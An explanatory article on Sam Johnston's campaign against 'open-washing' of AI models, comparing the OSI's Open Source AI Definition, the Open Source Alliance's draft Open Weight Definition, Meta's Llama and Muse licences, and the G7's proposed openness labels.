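# Sam Johnston on open-washing of AI models such as Meta's Llama

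## Who Sam Johnston is and what the dispute is about

Sam Johnston, an Australian technology executive, argued in 2024 and early 2025 that an AI model is open source only if its licence sets no limits on who may use it or for what, and anyone can obtain its training data. Johnston calls a model released under a free licence but without its training data "open weight". Meta called its Llama models open source in 2023 and again in 2024, but they are not open source by Johnston's definition.

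The dispute concerns "open-washing", critics' term for presenting a product as more open than its licence and released parts make it. Bruce Perens, who wrote the definition of open source that the software industry has used since 1998, described it to FOSS Force (2025) as "saying that something was open source when it was not". Johnston's group, the Open Source Alliance, used the word more narrowly. Its press release *Open Weight Definition Aims to Prevent Open Source AI "Open Washing"* (2025) applies it to vendors that label a model open source but withhold essential components, above all the training data. This usage takes a side in the dispute because it assumes that open source AI must include the data. It therefore covers a company that releases its weights under an ordinary open source licence but keeps its data private, while Perens's wording covers that company only if one already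 accepts the same assumption.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) is the non-profit that maintains Perens's definition and approves licences under it. It agrees with Johnston about Llama, but they disagree about models whose makers describe their training data in detail without releasing all of it.

### Johnston's role and interest

Johnston came to AI from cloud computing, the renting of computing power over the internet. An older author biography, CircleID's *Sam Johnston*, lists jobs at Citrix, Google and Equinix and work on cloud security, standards and interoperability. Johnston also rewrote Wikipedia's article on cloud computing and had earlier tried to protect the term "Open Cloud". In *An open letter to the community regarding "Open Cloud"*, Johnston proposed a body in the spirit of the OSI to "define and protect" the term, with a trademark application pending in the United States.

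More recently, according to SoCal Linux Expo's speaker biography *Sam Johnston*, Johnston has sat on the board of Kwaai, a non-profit AI lab, and led its work on a Personal Artificial Intelligence Operating System (pAI-OS), software meant to let people use AI while keeping control of their own data. The biography also lists Johnston as convenor of the Open Source Alliance, which took part in the AI Action Summit, an intergovernmental meeting in Paris in February 2025.

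Writing as samj (2024) on a mailing list for Debian, a volunteer-built version of the Linux operating system, Johnston warned that the OSI's planned definition of open source AI "poses an existential threat to our pAI-OS project". Slashdot's *New 'Open Source AI Definition' Criticized for Not Opening Training Data* repeats this warning and identifies samj as a long-time Debian developer.

Johnston also copied several blog posts to the OSI's discussion forum, where the account now appears as anon18632855. One of them, *Open Weights or Open Source AI?* (2024), is signed "Sam". In it, Johnston complains that Meta's branding makes life difficult for "actual Open Source projects" like pAI-OS, and suggests that pAI-OS has a better claim than Llama to the title "Linux of AI". Two other forum posts from October 2024, *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI* and *Squaring the Circle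 of Open Source AI without Data*, are unsigned. They mention "my Kwaai time" and coding for pAI-OS, so Johnston very probably wrote them, though a colleague could have.

Johnston was asking for a rule that would keep a far larger company from using a label that pAI-OS wanted for itself. That doesn't make his argument wrong, but it is a good reason to check it against licences and releases, which anyone can do.

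### What a company can release

Ordinary software starts as source code, text that programmers write and can read, and a compiler turns it into a file that a computer runs. To make a language model, developers gather a very large body of text, called the training data, and write training code, which cleans the text and feeds it to the model. Training gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model gets good at predicting the text. A model may have billions of weights. Running the finished model also requires its architecture, which is the plan of the calculation that uses the weights, and inference code, which carries out that calculation.

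A person who has the weights, the architecture and the inference code can run the model on their own machine, without the maker's servers. As the Open Source Alliance's *Open Weight Definition (OWD)* (2025) concedes, they can also study the model to a degree by watching what it produces for given inputs, and modify it by fine-tuning (training it further on new examples). They cannot fully remove data that the model has already learned from or retrain it from scratch, and they will have trouble tracing a bias to its origin.

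Training code shows how the developers filtered their data and what settings they chose. Someone with their own data can use it to train a model of the same kind, though not the same model.

Someone with the training data can look up what the model learned from and remove what they object to. If they also have the training code, they can train a new version, though few could afford to. Slashdot reports that an August 2024 study found many developers lack the computing power even to run such models, and training a large one takes far more. Most users would benefit from open data mainly because a university or a rival company could do the checking and retraining for them.

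The Open Source Initiative (OSI) also criticizes weights-only releases. In its article on open weights, it describes them as a glimpse of the model's final state, which makes it hard for others to replicate, audit or properly understand the training.

### The four freedoms and the Open Source Definition

Both sides measure a release against four freedoms from the free software movement. The Free Software Foundation's *What is Free Software?* numbers them from zero: to run a program for any purpose, to study and change it, to pass on copies, and to pass on changed copies. The Foundation adds that studying and changing a program require access to its source code. Writers on AI, including Johnston, usually group the same freedoms as use, study, modify and share.

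The Open Source Definition (OSD) is a list of ten criteria that protect these freedoms in practice. It derives from Debian's guidelines on what software it may ship, and Perens was the main author of both. Most of the criteria concern the licence. Under the Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition* (2006), for instance, a licence may not stop anyone from selling or giving away the software as part of a larger collection, and may not demand a royalty for this. Other criteria rule out discrimination against persons, groups or fields of endeavour. The second criterion requires the program itself to come with its source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program".

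The OSI approves licences but not products. A developer who publishes source code under an approved licence can call the program open source without asking permission. The OSI also has no trademark on the phrase. Johnston observed in the discussion under *Open Weights or Open Source AI?* that companies have kept to the definition largely out of deference. The example given there is Microsoft, which does not claim that Windows is open source. Meta broke with that custom by calling Llama open source, and the OSI could do little except object publicly.

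### What the Open Source AI Definition requires

For AI, there was no agreement on how to apply the second criterion, because people disagreed about which form of a model a programmer would prefer to modify. Johnston, following Perens, says the training data is the source. The OSI spent two years on a different answer, the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), and released version 1.0 in October 2024.

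The Open Source Initiative (OSI) begins that text with the four freedoms and then sets out what a developer has to provide. Developers must release the complete source code for training and running the system, including the programs that processed and filtered the data, under OSI-approved licences. They must also release the weights and other parameters under "OSI-approved terms". The OSI's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the OSI avoided the word "licence" here because nobody yet knows what legal instrument, if any, weights need.

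OSAID requires "data information" rather than the training data itself. This information must be detailed enough "so that a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". Developers must fully describe all the data they trained on, including where it came from and how they obtained, selected, labelled and filtered it. They must also list all the publicly available data and all the data that third parties will supply, even for a fee, and state where to get it.

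In its answers the Open Source Initiative sorts training data into four classes:

- Open data, which anyone may copy, change and reshare. Developers must share it.
- Public data, which others can inspect for as long as it stays online. Developers must say where it is.
- Obtainable data, which others can get, sometimes only by paying. Here too developers must say where.
- Unshareable data, such as personal medical records. Developers must describe it closely enough that, for example, a hospital could build a dataset of the same structure from its own patients.

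The answers include a duty to share open data, but the definition requires only descriptions and lists, so a developer could apparently follow the wording of OSAID 1.0 without publishing any training data.

OSAID applies the same requirements to bare weights as to a complete system, so a weights-only release fails it. Llama 2 failed when volunteers tested the definition on existing models, although the OSI does not treat those tests as certifications. Johnston's disagreement with the OSI is therefore about obtainable and unshareable data. In the Debian message, samj supported a compromise that would have excluded both but still allowed public collections such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, most of which have no open licence.

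### The sequence of events

- 8 June 2023: Meeker (2023), in *Toward an Open Weights Definition*, asked for comments on a first definition of open weights, a project of the investment firm OSS Capital. Johnston's draft came a year and a half later.
- 18 July 2023: Meta (2023) introduced Llama 2 as "the next generation of our open source large language model". The OSI objected the same month that Meta's restrictions on use ruled the label out, as Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason'* recalls.
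- July 2024: Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter in praise of open source AI along with Llama 3.1. LWN's *Zuckerberg* quotes its claim that open source will keep power over AI from collecting in a few companies.
- September 2024: On the day Zuckerberg announced Llama 3.2, Johnston posted *Open Weights or Open Source AI?* to the OSI forum. If Meta would only say "Open Weights", Johnston wrote, "there wouldn't be another word said about it". (The draft of January 2025 sets a higher bar for that label.)
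- 15 October 2024: Johnston published a blog essay under the title "The OSI lacks competence to define open source AI". Gall (2024), in *The Open Source AI Definition*, quotes its warning that a weak definition would let "opaque open-washed offerings from commercial vendors" crowd out projects like Johnston's.
- 28 October 2024: The OSI released OSAID 1.0. Its head, Stefano Maffulli, wanted to get policymakers and developers on the same page, according to Slashdot's *We Finally Have an 'Official' Definition For Open Source AI*. Within a week Johnston was pointing Slashdot's readers to a petition that would keep the OSD as the sole definition of open source.
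- 22 January 2025: The Open Source Alliance presented its draft Open Weight Definition (OWD) at a smaller Paris meeting, the Paris Open Source AI Summit, and invited public comment. Bridgwater (2025), in *Open Weight Definition Adds Balance To Open Source AI Integrity*, covered it for Forbes the same day.
- 11 February 2025: The Alliance presented the OWD again at the AI Action Summit. It had promised a final version for the occasion, but the repository that holds the text, OpenWeight's *Open Weight Definition (OWD)*, gives its status as "Draft v0.1".

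Neither definition ended the argument. In September 2025 Perens told FOSS Force that open-washing was still the problem a year after OSAID, and that most AI vendors, most glaringly Meta, had not accepted the OSI as an authority. The G7 governments have since written, in a paper on AI openness that the analyst firm RedMonk summarised, that the meaning of "Open-Weight or Open Source AI remains contested".

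## Why Johnston says weights without training data are not open source

Llama fails Johnston's tests for both licence and training data, so OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper is a clearer example of the data problem. Johnston used Whisper to transcribe all eighteen of the OSI's public meetings on its definition, then complained about it in *The Missing Third Leg*, a forum post signed "Sam". OpenAI released Whisper's code and weights under the MIT licence, which the OSI approves, so users can run it and pass it on. But OpenAI gave them almost none of the recordings used to develop it, only links to outside sources and the subtitles for a few dozen clips of a television show. In Johnston's view, they therefore can't study Whisper properly, or modify it beyond "very limited fine-tuning".

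The argument runs like this:

1. Open source has to secure all four freedoms.
2. Nobody can study a model properly, or change it in every way they might want, without its training data.
3. So the training data is the model's source.
4. A release that withholds the source is not open source.

Hardly anyone disputes the first step in principle, but people disagree about how much of each freedom a release must secure. In *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, Johnston calls it a sleight of hand to treat a model as modifiable because users can make some modifications. He quotes the Free Software Foundation's rule that a program is not free if users may make only changes "someone else considers an improvement". That rule is about developers who vet changes. A company that keeps its training data private does not vet changes, but it remains the only one able to make some of them.

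Unlike Johnston, the OSI also had to produce a definition that some real AI systems met, because its board required this. One forum participant suggested that perhaps no current system upholds all four freedoms, and a definition that excluded every current system would have failed the board's condition.

### Whether the data is the source

In the answers it published with *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the OSI agrees that training data is important for studying a model but denies that practitioners necessarily need it to modify one. It also rejects the comparison between training data and source code. People write the Linux kernel's source code, which others can read and anyone can use to reliably rebuild the same binary. A model picks up its abilities during training, and even its creators struggle to repeat a training run exactly.

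In an unsigned comment under *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI*, a commenter who is very probably Johnston replies that practitioners do work on the data, selecting, filtering and de-duplicating it before they "compile" it into a model. The commenter concludes that data must be the preferred form because it is "the only form for making many/most modifications".

That conclusion goes too far, because the preferred form depends on the change. Someone who wants a model to write in a company's house style would much rather start from the finished weights than from a copy of the web. Data alone is also not enough to rebuild a model. A commenter on *Draft v.0.0.9 of the Open Source AI Definition* pointed out that if every compiled copy of the database program PostgreSQL vanished, the commenter could recreate it from source, but recreating a model's weights takes both the code and the data.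 The Open Source Alliance's slogan, "for AI, the data is the source", is therefore true only if it means that the data is part of the source. Perens, who shares Johnston's view, adds in Cassel's *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition* (2024) that some systems keep learning while people use them, so their source keeps growing.

Johnston needs only the weaker claim, and the OSI nearly grants it. The OSI lists "all legally shareable data used in the training process" as part of the preferred form, and its chair, Tracy Hinds, told Gall that the form includes "the data itself, unless it's illegal to distribute". But whether a company may lawfully share data doesn't affect whether programmers need it to make changes. Defence and aerospace firms are often forbidden to publish their source code, as one forum participant pointed out, yet nobody proposes to call their binaries open source.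 The OSI may have good practical reasons to exempt data that can't legally be shared, but those reasons don't show that the data isn't part of the source.

### What retraining can change and fine-tuning cannot

In the discussion under *Open Weights or Open Source AI?*, Johnston compares Llama with a model trained on Common Crawl. If public libraries want a version of the Common Crawl model trained without pornography, their developers can download the same snapshots of the web, find and delete the pages they object to, and run the training code again from the beginning.

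The libraries can't look at the pages Llama was trained on, so they have to fine-tune it. Fine-tuning costs far less than training from scratch and can change the tone of the model's answers, the requests it refuses and its skill at a specialised task. The libraries could teach Llama to decline sexual requests, but a determined user may still get the material back, because what Llama learned from any one page is spread across billions of weights and nobody knows how to find and remove all of it. Users also can't redesign the model, for example by changing the number of layers, without training it again. Marcus, in *Open-source is NOT the same as open-weight*, compares such a release to a cake without its recipe, where the buyer can add icing but can't change the ingredients.

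Fine-tuning is not enough, because it doesn't give people the freedom to make deeper changes to a model and is little help with study. An academic replying to *The Missing Third Leg* gave the example of a researcher who wants to show that a new training method beats Whisper's. The researcher has to train on the same data, because otherwise the improvement may come from the data. Some people still consider fine-tuning modification enough, and many users will never want more. Hinds told Gall of groups who believe that the weights and architecture suffice for both study and modification. The OSI disagrees, and reaffirmed this in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*.

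One weakness of the Common Crawl example is that it doesn't distinguish Johnston's position from the OSI's. OSAID already requires developers to list their public data and publish all their training code. A model trained only on Common Crawl could therefore pass both Johnston's data test and the OSI's, while Llama and Whisper fail both. Johnston called Whisper exactly the kind of model the OSI wanted to certify, but in the same post he complained that OpenAI withheld the data-preparation code, which OSAID 1.0 requires.

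The two sides disagree about a model trained on Common Crawl plus, say, a private archive. The OSI says users can drop the private part and retrain on the rest. The comment under *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI* replies that nobody can remove data they don't have. Strictly speaking, users can leave the archive out, but they can't check it for pornography, keep only the acceptable part, or predict how much worse the model will be without it.

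### Which data Johnston would accept

The OSI first set out its four classes of training data in the answers accompanying its October 2024 release candidate, and it allowed all four. A commenter on *The Open Source AI Definition v.1.0-RC1 is available for comments*, again unnamed and very probably Johnston, accepts two of them.

| Class of data | Example | Johnston's verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
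| Open | Text collections under Creative Commons licences | Accept | Anyone may use, change and reshare them |
| Public | Common Crawl | Accept as a compromise | Anyone can inspect it and retrain on it |
| Obtainable, including for a fee | The New York Times archive | Reject | The price shuts out almost everyone |
| Unshareable | Patient records | Reject | Outsiders cannot study them or retrain on them |

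Open source has always allowed people to charge for code, but anyone who buys a copy may give it away, which keeps the price near zero. A buyer of the Times archive gets no such right, and the comment puts the archive's price at $50 million to $200 million. The comment also calls charging for the data discrimination against persons, which the Open Source Definition forbids. That is a stretch, because the clause limits what a licence may say, not what a seller may charge. The lack of a right to reshare is a much stronger reason to reject paid data.

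It also creates a problem for Johnston's own compromise. Common Crawl does not own the pages in its archive and cannot license them. Someone replying to *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI* supported accepting public data, but warned that this would not guarantee anyone the right to redistribute it. The Open Source Definition requires that users be allowed to distribute the source, so if the data is the source, a model trained on Common Crawl does not meet that requirement.

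*Squaring the Circle* says that Johnston would prefer open licences for training data but that nobody is seriously asking for them any more, and Johnston's comment on the release candidate calls them "a bridge too far". Developers can't license data that other people own, so very few models would qualify if open licences were required. Requiring only public data preserves the ability to study and retrain a model, but gives up the right to share the source. The draft Open Weight Definition of January 2025 may be stricter, because it reserves "open source" for models whose data is available and "appropriately licensed". It doesn't explain what licence would be appropriate for a web crawl.

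Karsten Wade, a long-time open source advocate who posts as quaid, proposed writing this compromise into the OSI's definition. *Proposal to achieve consensus for the 1.0 release* (2024) suggested that version 1.0 cover only open and public data and leave the other two classes for a possible version 1.1. Wade argued that a strict definition could be loosened later, but a loose one could not be tightened: "Once the toothpaste has left the tube, it's not going back in." Johnston called the proposal "something I could get behind". The OSI's side replied that it would confine open source AI to a niche and put off a problem that people had already discussed for almost three years.

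Wade had earlier suggested a softer approach in *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition*, which was to give a separate label, "D-", to developers who could not release their data for reasons outside their control. Johnston was willing to settle for something similar if the OSI would not require data, and suggested calling it "Open Source AI Lite".

### Emacs and patient records

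In *How we passed the AI conundrums*, the OSI compares missing data to a proprietary system library, a part of the operating system that other programs rely on. The text editor Emacs is open source even on a Mac, where it needs Apple's closed libraries to run. The OSI argues that a model can likewise be open source even if some of its data is closed. Developers of a bone cancer detector who aren't allowed to share their X-rays can publish their code, a full description and an anonymised sample, and another hospital can train a "slightly different" system on its own images.

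Johnston replies that people can run Emacs on a Mac and verify what it does, whereas a model's output depends on its data in a way that a program's output does not depend on a library. The first point is weak, because people can also run a model and watch what it does. The second is better, because all of Emacs's own source is public and the library is a separate product that every Mac owner already has, whereas the X-rays were used to train the detector itself. How much the second hospital's system differs will depend on its patients and scanners, and the OSI gives no evidence that the difference would be slight.

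The analogy fails, but the medical case behind it is harder to dismiss. Johnston answers that patients can consent to sharing their data, and another participant pointed to clinical trial data that anyone can already download. Neither point helps when patients refuse. Under Johnston's rule, a hospital's model would then not be open source. That seems tolerable, because the hospital could still publish the weights and code without the label.

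### Size, copyright and data that disappears

Stephen O'Grady, an analyst at RedMonk, agreed with Johnston that without the data users can't study a model fully or "modify it deeply". But he thought requiring the data would be difficult because training sets are unwieldy and developers may have no right to release them. Interconnects' *On the current definition of open-source AI* makes the legal objection more strongly, arguing that no workable definition can require people to commit potentially illegal acts.

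Johnston's rule avoids most of this, because it doesn't ask developers to distribute anything that is already public. Amazon hosts Common Crawl's petabytes of data free of charge. A participant in the forum described a model built on satellite images that anyone can download from a government server but nobody else may republish. Its developer could meet Johnston's rule by publishing exact download instructions. A company that has crawled the web itself would have more work. Another participant suggested publishing each page's address, the time of the crawl and a hash, a short code for checking whether the page has changed since.

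Using a public web crawl does not remove the copyright risk. Johnston warns that owners of paid collections will sue, and notes that The New York Times has asked a court to order the destruction of models trained on its articles. But a web crawl also contains newspaper articles that nobody licensed, and a paying customer at least has a contract. Johnston relies on Common Crawl's procedure for removing pages when owners complain, but this does not affect models already trained on those pages. According to a reply under *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful*, Japan has allowed training on copyrighted material since 2009, while the American defence of fair use does not carry over well to other countries.

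Disappearing data is a more serious problem. Shuji Sado, who has translated the OSI's texts into Japanese for many years, raised it with the example of Japan's National Institute of Informatics. The institute has published models of up to 172 billion weights along with all their training data, under open licences, yet doesn't call them open source. Sado suspects that it fears losing the label if any of the data goes missing. Johnston accepts that a model whose data vanished would "immediately and automatically drop out of compliance", just as a Linux distribution would if the server with its source code failed. He proposed a machine-readable list of the data and a service to check that everything on it was still online and unchanged.

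The comparison with Linux doesn't quite work, because anyone with a copy of the Linux source may put it back online, while often nobody has the right to do that with a web page. A checking service would detect the loss but not repair it. So this objection still applies to public data, and a developer who did everything right could lose the label because a stranger took down a website. Openly licensed data has much less of this problem, since anyone may keep and share a copy.

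### How many models would qualify

The OSI warned in 2024 that freely shareable data was only "a tiny fraction" of what powerful systems need. The developer Simon Willison defended its decision by arguing that no model trained only on openly licensed data came close to the best open-weight models. Both were talking about openly licensed data, but Johnston asks for less than that. The supply of such data has also grown. Cassel reports that the French company Pleias released more than two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of permissively licensed text two weeks after OSAID came out. Researchers have since trained 7-billion-weight models on openly licensed text that compete with the Llama 2 model of that size. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, so this does not refute Willison's point about the best models.

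Hardly any of today's popular models would pass. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (September 2026 edition) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none ships "the data recipe the OSI definition asks for". Mozilla confuses two definitions here. The recipe is an OSAID requirement, but the ten points listed underneath are the OSI's criteria for software, which do not mention training data. Johnston also wants more than a recipe, which describes the data without necessarily giving anyone access to it. In May 2026, RedMonk found that half of the forty models in its sample that were not closed had an OSI-approved licence, but none met the OSI's definition of open source AI, with or without open data.

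The objection is therefore true of the leading models, but it applies to the OSI's definition about as much as to Johnston's. The OSI accepted descriptions of training data in place of the data itself partly to keep open source AI from becoming a niche, and two years later none of the major models RedMonk surveyed meet its definition.

Some less prominent models do much better. Five passed when volunteers tested the OSI's drafts in 2024: Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5. The choice of rule matters for Pythia because its training data was under legal challenge in the United States, and the OSI wanted a definition that would include the model. Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle, publishes OLMo's training data, and the European Open Source AI Index rates OLMo much more open than Llama. Marcus also names Nvidia's Nemotron, but repeats Nvidia's description of it ("open weights, training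 data, and recipes"), which does not establish that Nvidia released all the data.

The best-documented recent case is Apertus, which a Swiss public consortium trained on public supercomputers. Mozilla says the consortium "released all of it: weights, data, training code". The developers' technical report, which Falk quotes in *What would it take for AI to be open?*, is more careful, promising source code, final and intermediate weights, and "reproducibility scripts for training data", which rebuild the dataset. Falk's list of what the project released also includes data on Hugging Face. Working scripts would satisfy Johnston's compromise for as long as the underlying sources stay online, but they would not satisfy a demand for openly licensed data. The report also says that the developers used a ready-made reward model, which scores answers, in the later stages of training. Anyone tracing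 Apertus all the way back would need to know what went into that model too.

### The cost of retraining

Retraining a large model costs more than almost any user can pay, and Johnston's argument doesn't change that. The comment on the release candidate cites an estimate of $2 billion to $2.5 billion for training GPT-5 to show that paid data would limit open source AI to billionaires. At that price, it would be limited to billionaires even if the data were free. Compiling an ordinary program, by contrast, takes a home computer minutes or hours, so ordinary programmers have always been able to exercise the freedom to modify software.

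Johnston could fairly answer that the four freedoms are permissions and don't include the computing power to use them. Many more people can also train small models. The objection therefore doesn't refute the definition, but it lowers the practical value of the freedom to modify, which the library example depends on. The freedom to study is less affected. Johnston told Cassel that open data would let users confirm that a model had not learned from proprietary material, and let minorities look for bias. Both checks take work on a dataset of that size, but neither requires training a model.

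## Restricted licences, Llama and the Open Weight Definition

Llama also fails Johnston's licence test, which is easier to apply than his data test because Meta publishes the licence terms. Johnston examined the terms of Llama 3.2 in *Open Weights or Open Source AI?* in September 2024. Llama 3.2 included text-only models with 1 and 3 billion weights, and larger models with 11 and 90 billion that also accept images.

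Johnston concluded that users get limited freedom to use and share Llama, and not much more. Meta's terms do limit both, but several of his examples overstate the limits.

### Johnston's examples and Meta's text

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) grants a free, worldwide right to use, copy, change and distribute the models, subject to conditions. One condition is that users follow an Acceptable Use Policy, which Meta reproduces in full on *Llama 3.2 1B*, the download page for the smallest model.

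Johnston's first example is a start-up that wants to build a robo-advisor, a program that manages people's investments. He says the terms rule this out, but the policy prohibits only the "unauthorized or unlicensed practice" of a profession such as finance, law or medicine. The start-up may build on Llama if it has the permits its regulator requires. Without them, it would usually be breaking the law whatever software it used.

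Johnston joked that Llama's users can't exercise their rights under the Second Amendment, which protects the right to bear arms in the United States. He is right at least about the wording of the policy, which prohibits uses related to "Guns and illegal weapons". "Illegal" seems not to apply to guns, so even a lawful gun shop would take a risk by putting a Llama chatbot on its website. However, the item is under a heading about activities that risk death or injury, so a lawyer could argue for a narrower reading.

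Johnston also says that a company that used Llama to teach its staff about phishing, which is fraud by fake message, would "go directly to jail". The policy prohibits fraud, impersonating people without their consent and, more generally, intentional deception, but it has no rule against teaching. A sample phishing email on a slide deceives nobody, but some companies test their staff by sending them a fake email without warning, and the wording appears to prohibit that. The penalty is not jail, but Meta may end the licence, and the user must then delete the model.

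Johnston's largest mistake is his claim that the licence "self-destructs once you have a certain (large) number of users". Meta applies the user test only once. A company needs Meta's permission if its products had more than 700 million monthly users in the calendar month before the release date, which for Llama 3.2 means August 2024. A company that passed that number in 2025 keeps its rights to Llama 3.2. It would need permission for a later version only if that version's licence repeated the test with a new date.

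Meta counts the users of everything that a licensee and its affiliates offer, whether or not the product contains Llama. Johnston suspected that Meta wanted to keep its competitors from using the model. The wording fits that suspicion, because the restriction applies to companies that were already huge on release day but not to those that grow later. The licence does end automatically if a licensee sues Meta claiming that Llama infringes the licensee's intellectual property, but Johnston didn't mention this.

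Johnston called the "Built with Llama" notice "manageable-but-problematic", which is fair. Anyone who distributes a product containing Llama must display the notice prominently, and Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains that a footnote to a four-page article isn't enough. Anyone who trains a different model on Llama's output and distributes it must also start the new model's name with "Llama", even if it contains no part of Llama.

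In the European Union, Meta's Llama policy restricts only the models that accept images. It withholds them from people who live in the EU and from companies based there, but anyone in the EU may use a finished product that contains one. According to Meta, an EU resident who works for an American company may develop with these models at work, but not for private purposes. Johnston blamed the restriction on Meta's use of public social media posts as training data, though the policy itself gives no reason.

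### The OSI's verdicts and Meta's reply

Clause 5 of the Open Source Definition prohibits licences from discriminating against any person or group. The Llama licence discriminates against very large companies and against people and companies in the EU.

Under Clause 6, a licence must not restrict anyone from using the program in a particular field. Meta's policy prohibits using Llama for military work, the nuclear industry, guns and the operation of critical infrastructure, though much of this work is lawful. In Meta's own example, the company that runs the City of Burlington's electric grid may not use Llama to manage it. People with a prohibited use can write to Meta, which decides case by case, but a licence that allows any purpose should not require anyone to ask.

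The OSI has rejected the licences of Llama 2 and the Llama 3.x versions. *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* cites both clauses along with the freedom to use a model for any purpose. The verdict is correct, but two of the supporting statements are not. The OSI says that the newer licences exclude everyone in the EU from using the model, but the exclusion does not apply to text-only models or to end users. It also says that all the earlier restrictions remain, but Meta had dropped one. The Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences prohibited using the models' output to train other models, which Meta has allowed with attribution since Llama 3.1.

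Meta told the Open Source Initiative (OSI) in October 2024 that no single definition of open source AI exists. That is true, but the OSI points out that nobody needs its new AI definition to judge these licences, because they already fail its older definition of open source software. Even if Meta argued that weights are not software, the Llama agreement puts the same restrictions on the code for running and training the models, which is software.

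Meta is more cautious in its documents than in its advertising. The agreement describes the models as "Meta's proprietary Llama 3.2". Meta's FAQ includes the question "Are Llama models open source?" Meta doesn't answer yes or no, but describes the licence as "bespoke" and "commercial".

### The Open Weight Definition's ten criteria

If Llama isn't open source, it needs another name. The Open Weight Definition (OWD) offers one to some models that fail the Open Source Definition. Belshaw, in *What do we mean when we talk about 'openness' in (generative) AI?*, reprints its criteria, which in short are:

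1. Anyone may sell or give away the weights as part of a larger collection, without paying a royalty.
2. The product includes the weights in the form that practitioners actually use, or its maker tells people where to get them cheaply. Training checkpoints do not count, and compressed versions need a clear label.
3. The licence allows people to modify the weights and to distribute the result under the same terms.
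4. The licence explicitly permits people to distribute modified weights, though it may require a new name or version number.
5. The licence does not discriminate against any person or group.
6. The licence does not restrict use in any field, such as business or genetic research.
7. Everyone who receives the weights gets the same rights, without needing a further licence.
8. The rights do not depend on the weights staying inside a particular product.
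9. The licence puts no restrictions on other components that people distribute alongside the weights.
10. No term depends on a particular technology or style of interface.

The Open Source Alliance kept its Open Weight Definition (OWD) as close to the Open Source Definition as it could, and most of the criteria only replace "program" or "software" with "weights". The important change is in the second criterion, which requires weights in the form "in which a practitioner would use the weights" rather than the form a programmer would prefer to modify. If the data is the source, as Johnston holds, the OWD can't guarantee much about modification.

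This explains an apparent contradiction. In its January press release, the Open Source Alliance says that the OWD protects the freedoms to use and share a model, but not necessarily the freedoms to study and modify it. Yet the third criterion requires permission to modify. The release is about what people can do in practice, while the criterion is about what the licence allows. Similarly, someone who has a compiled program without its source code may have a licence to change it, but can't change it very well. Users of an open-weight model are somewhat better off, because they can fine-tune it.

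The Alliance blurred the distinction in February, when its second press release said that open-weight models "may allow" limited modification by fine-tuning, but the third criterion requires the licence to allow it. None of the draft's ten criteria requires the code that runs the model, though weights are of little use without it.

### Johnston's two uses of "open weight"

In September 2024, Johnston offered to drop the complaint if Meta would just say "Open Weights", a term he called "self-describing". He added that Meta was well within its rights to impose its conditions. The term here meant roughly that people could download the weights.

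Someone immediately replied to the post, asking in what sense Llama's weights were open when people could download them but not look inside. They suggested "Freeware weights" instead. Johnston answered, "It's not our job to regulate the term 'Open'".

In January, four months after Johnston advised Meta to call Llama "open weight", his group set criteria for the term. Criteria 5 and 6 of the OWD repeat the two clauses that Llama's licence breaks, so Llama is not an open-weight model under the OWD either. It may also fail the third criterion, because Meta's policy prohibits one kind of modification, the removal of safety measures. If Meta had taken Johnston's advice, it would have been misusing the label by January. Neither of the Alliance's press releases mentions Llama or explains the change.

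The OWD uses "open weight" much more strictly than Johnston's earlier remark did. One could defend that remark as an offer to end a quarrel over the words "open source", which didn't commit Johnston to a definition of anything else. But the stricter use is more helpful, since the looser one puts Llama in the same class as a model that anyone may use for anything. It also wasn't new, as the definition of open weights that Meeker proposed in June 2023 was meant to preserve the freedom to use a model for any purpose and the rule against discrimination.

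### Muse Glimmer, Muse Spark Open and a model with public data

In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a model with about 30 billion weights, under the Apache 2.0 licence, an ordinary open source licence that does not restrict who can use the model or for what purpose. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed the "clean" licence as "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

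Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the download page for compressed versions of the model, clearly marks them as compressed and directs people who want full precision to the original, as the OWD requires. Muse Glimmer therefore passes the OWD, and its licence passes the Open Source Definition. But Meta describes the training data in only one sentence, as a mixture of public data, third-party data and information from Meta's own products. Nobody outside Meta could reassemble that data, so in Johnston's view the model is not open source. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) nevertheless called it "open source" on the day of its release. That is open-washing by the Alliance's definition, although someone who looked only at the licence would see nothing wrong with it.

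In October, Meta released a much larger model, with 816 billion weights, and did what Johnston had asked for two years earlier. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) uses "open-weight" throughout and doesn't call the model open source. But the licence is again Meta's own, with "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model free of charge. Since "many" doesn't mean all, the model appears to fail the OWD's rule against discrimination, and perhaps its rule on fields of use. The release meets Johnston's standard of September 2024, but by the standard of January 2025, Meta has started to misuse "open weight" as it did "open source".

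A model trained entirely on Common Crawl and released with its weights and all its code under Apache 2.0 would easily meet the OWD. Whether it also qualifies for the stronger label of open source depends on which of Johnston's texts one follows. His compromise on public data would allow it, but the OWD's requirement for appropriately licensed data might not. Johnston described Common Crawl's conditions as "Llama-like Terms of Use". It is odd to reject a model because of such terms but accept them for training data, which he regards as the model's source, even if people can still retrain on that data. The openly licensed data of Japan's National Institute of Informatics avoids this problem.

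### The G7's four labels

In a non-binding paper of 29 May 2026, the G7 (2026) digital ministers proposed four labels for AI that its makers release free of charge:

- "Open Source AI with Open Data" comes with its weights, the code for running and training it, and all the training data, under an open source licence.
- "Open Source AI" meets the same conditions, except that a detailed description may replace any data that is legally or technically impossible to share.
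- "Open Weights AI" comes with its weights and the code for running it, under an open source licence.
- "Weights Available AI" comes with the same parts, but under a licence that restricts how people may use them.

For the last label, the G7 gives commercial, geographical and use-case restrictions as examples. Llama 3.2 has all three.

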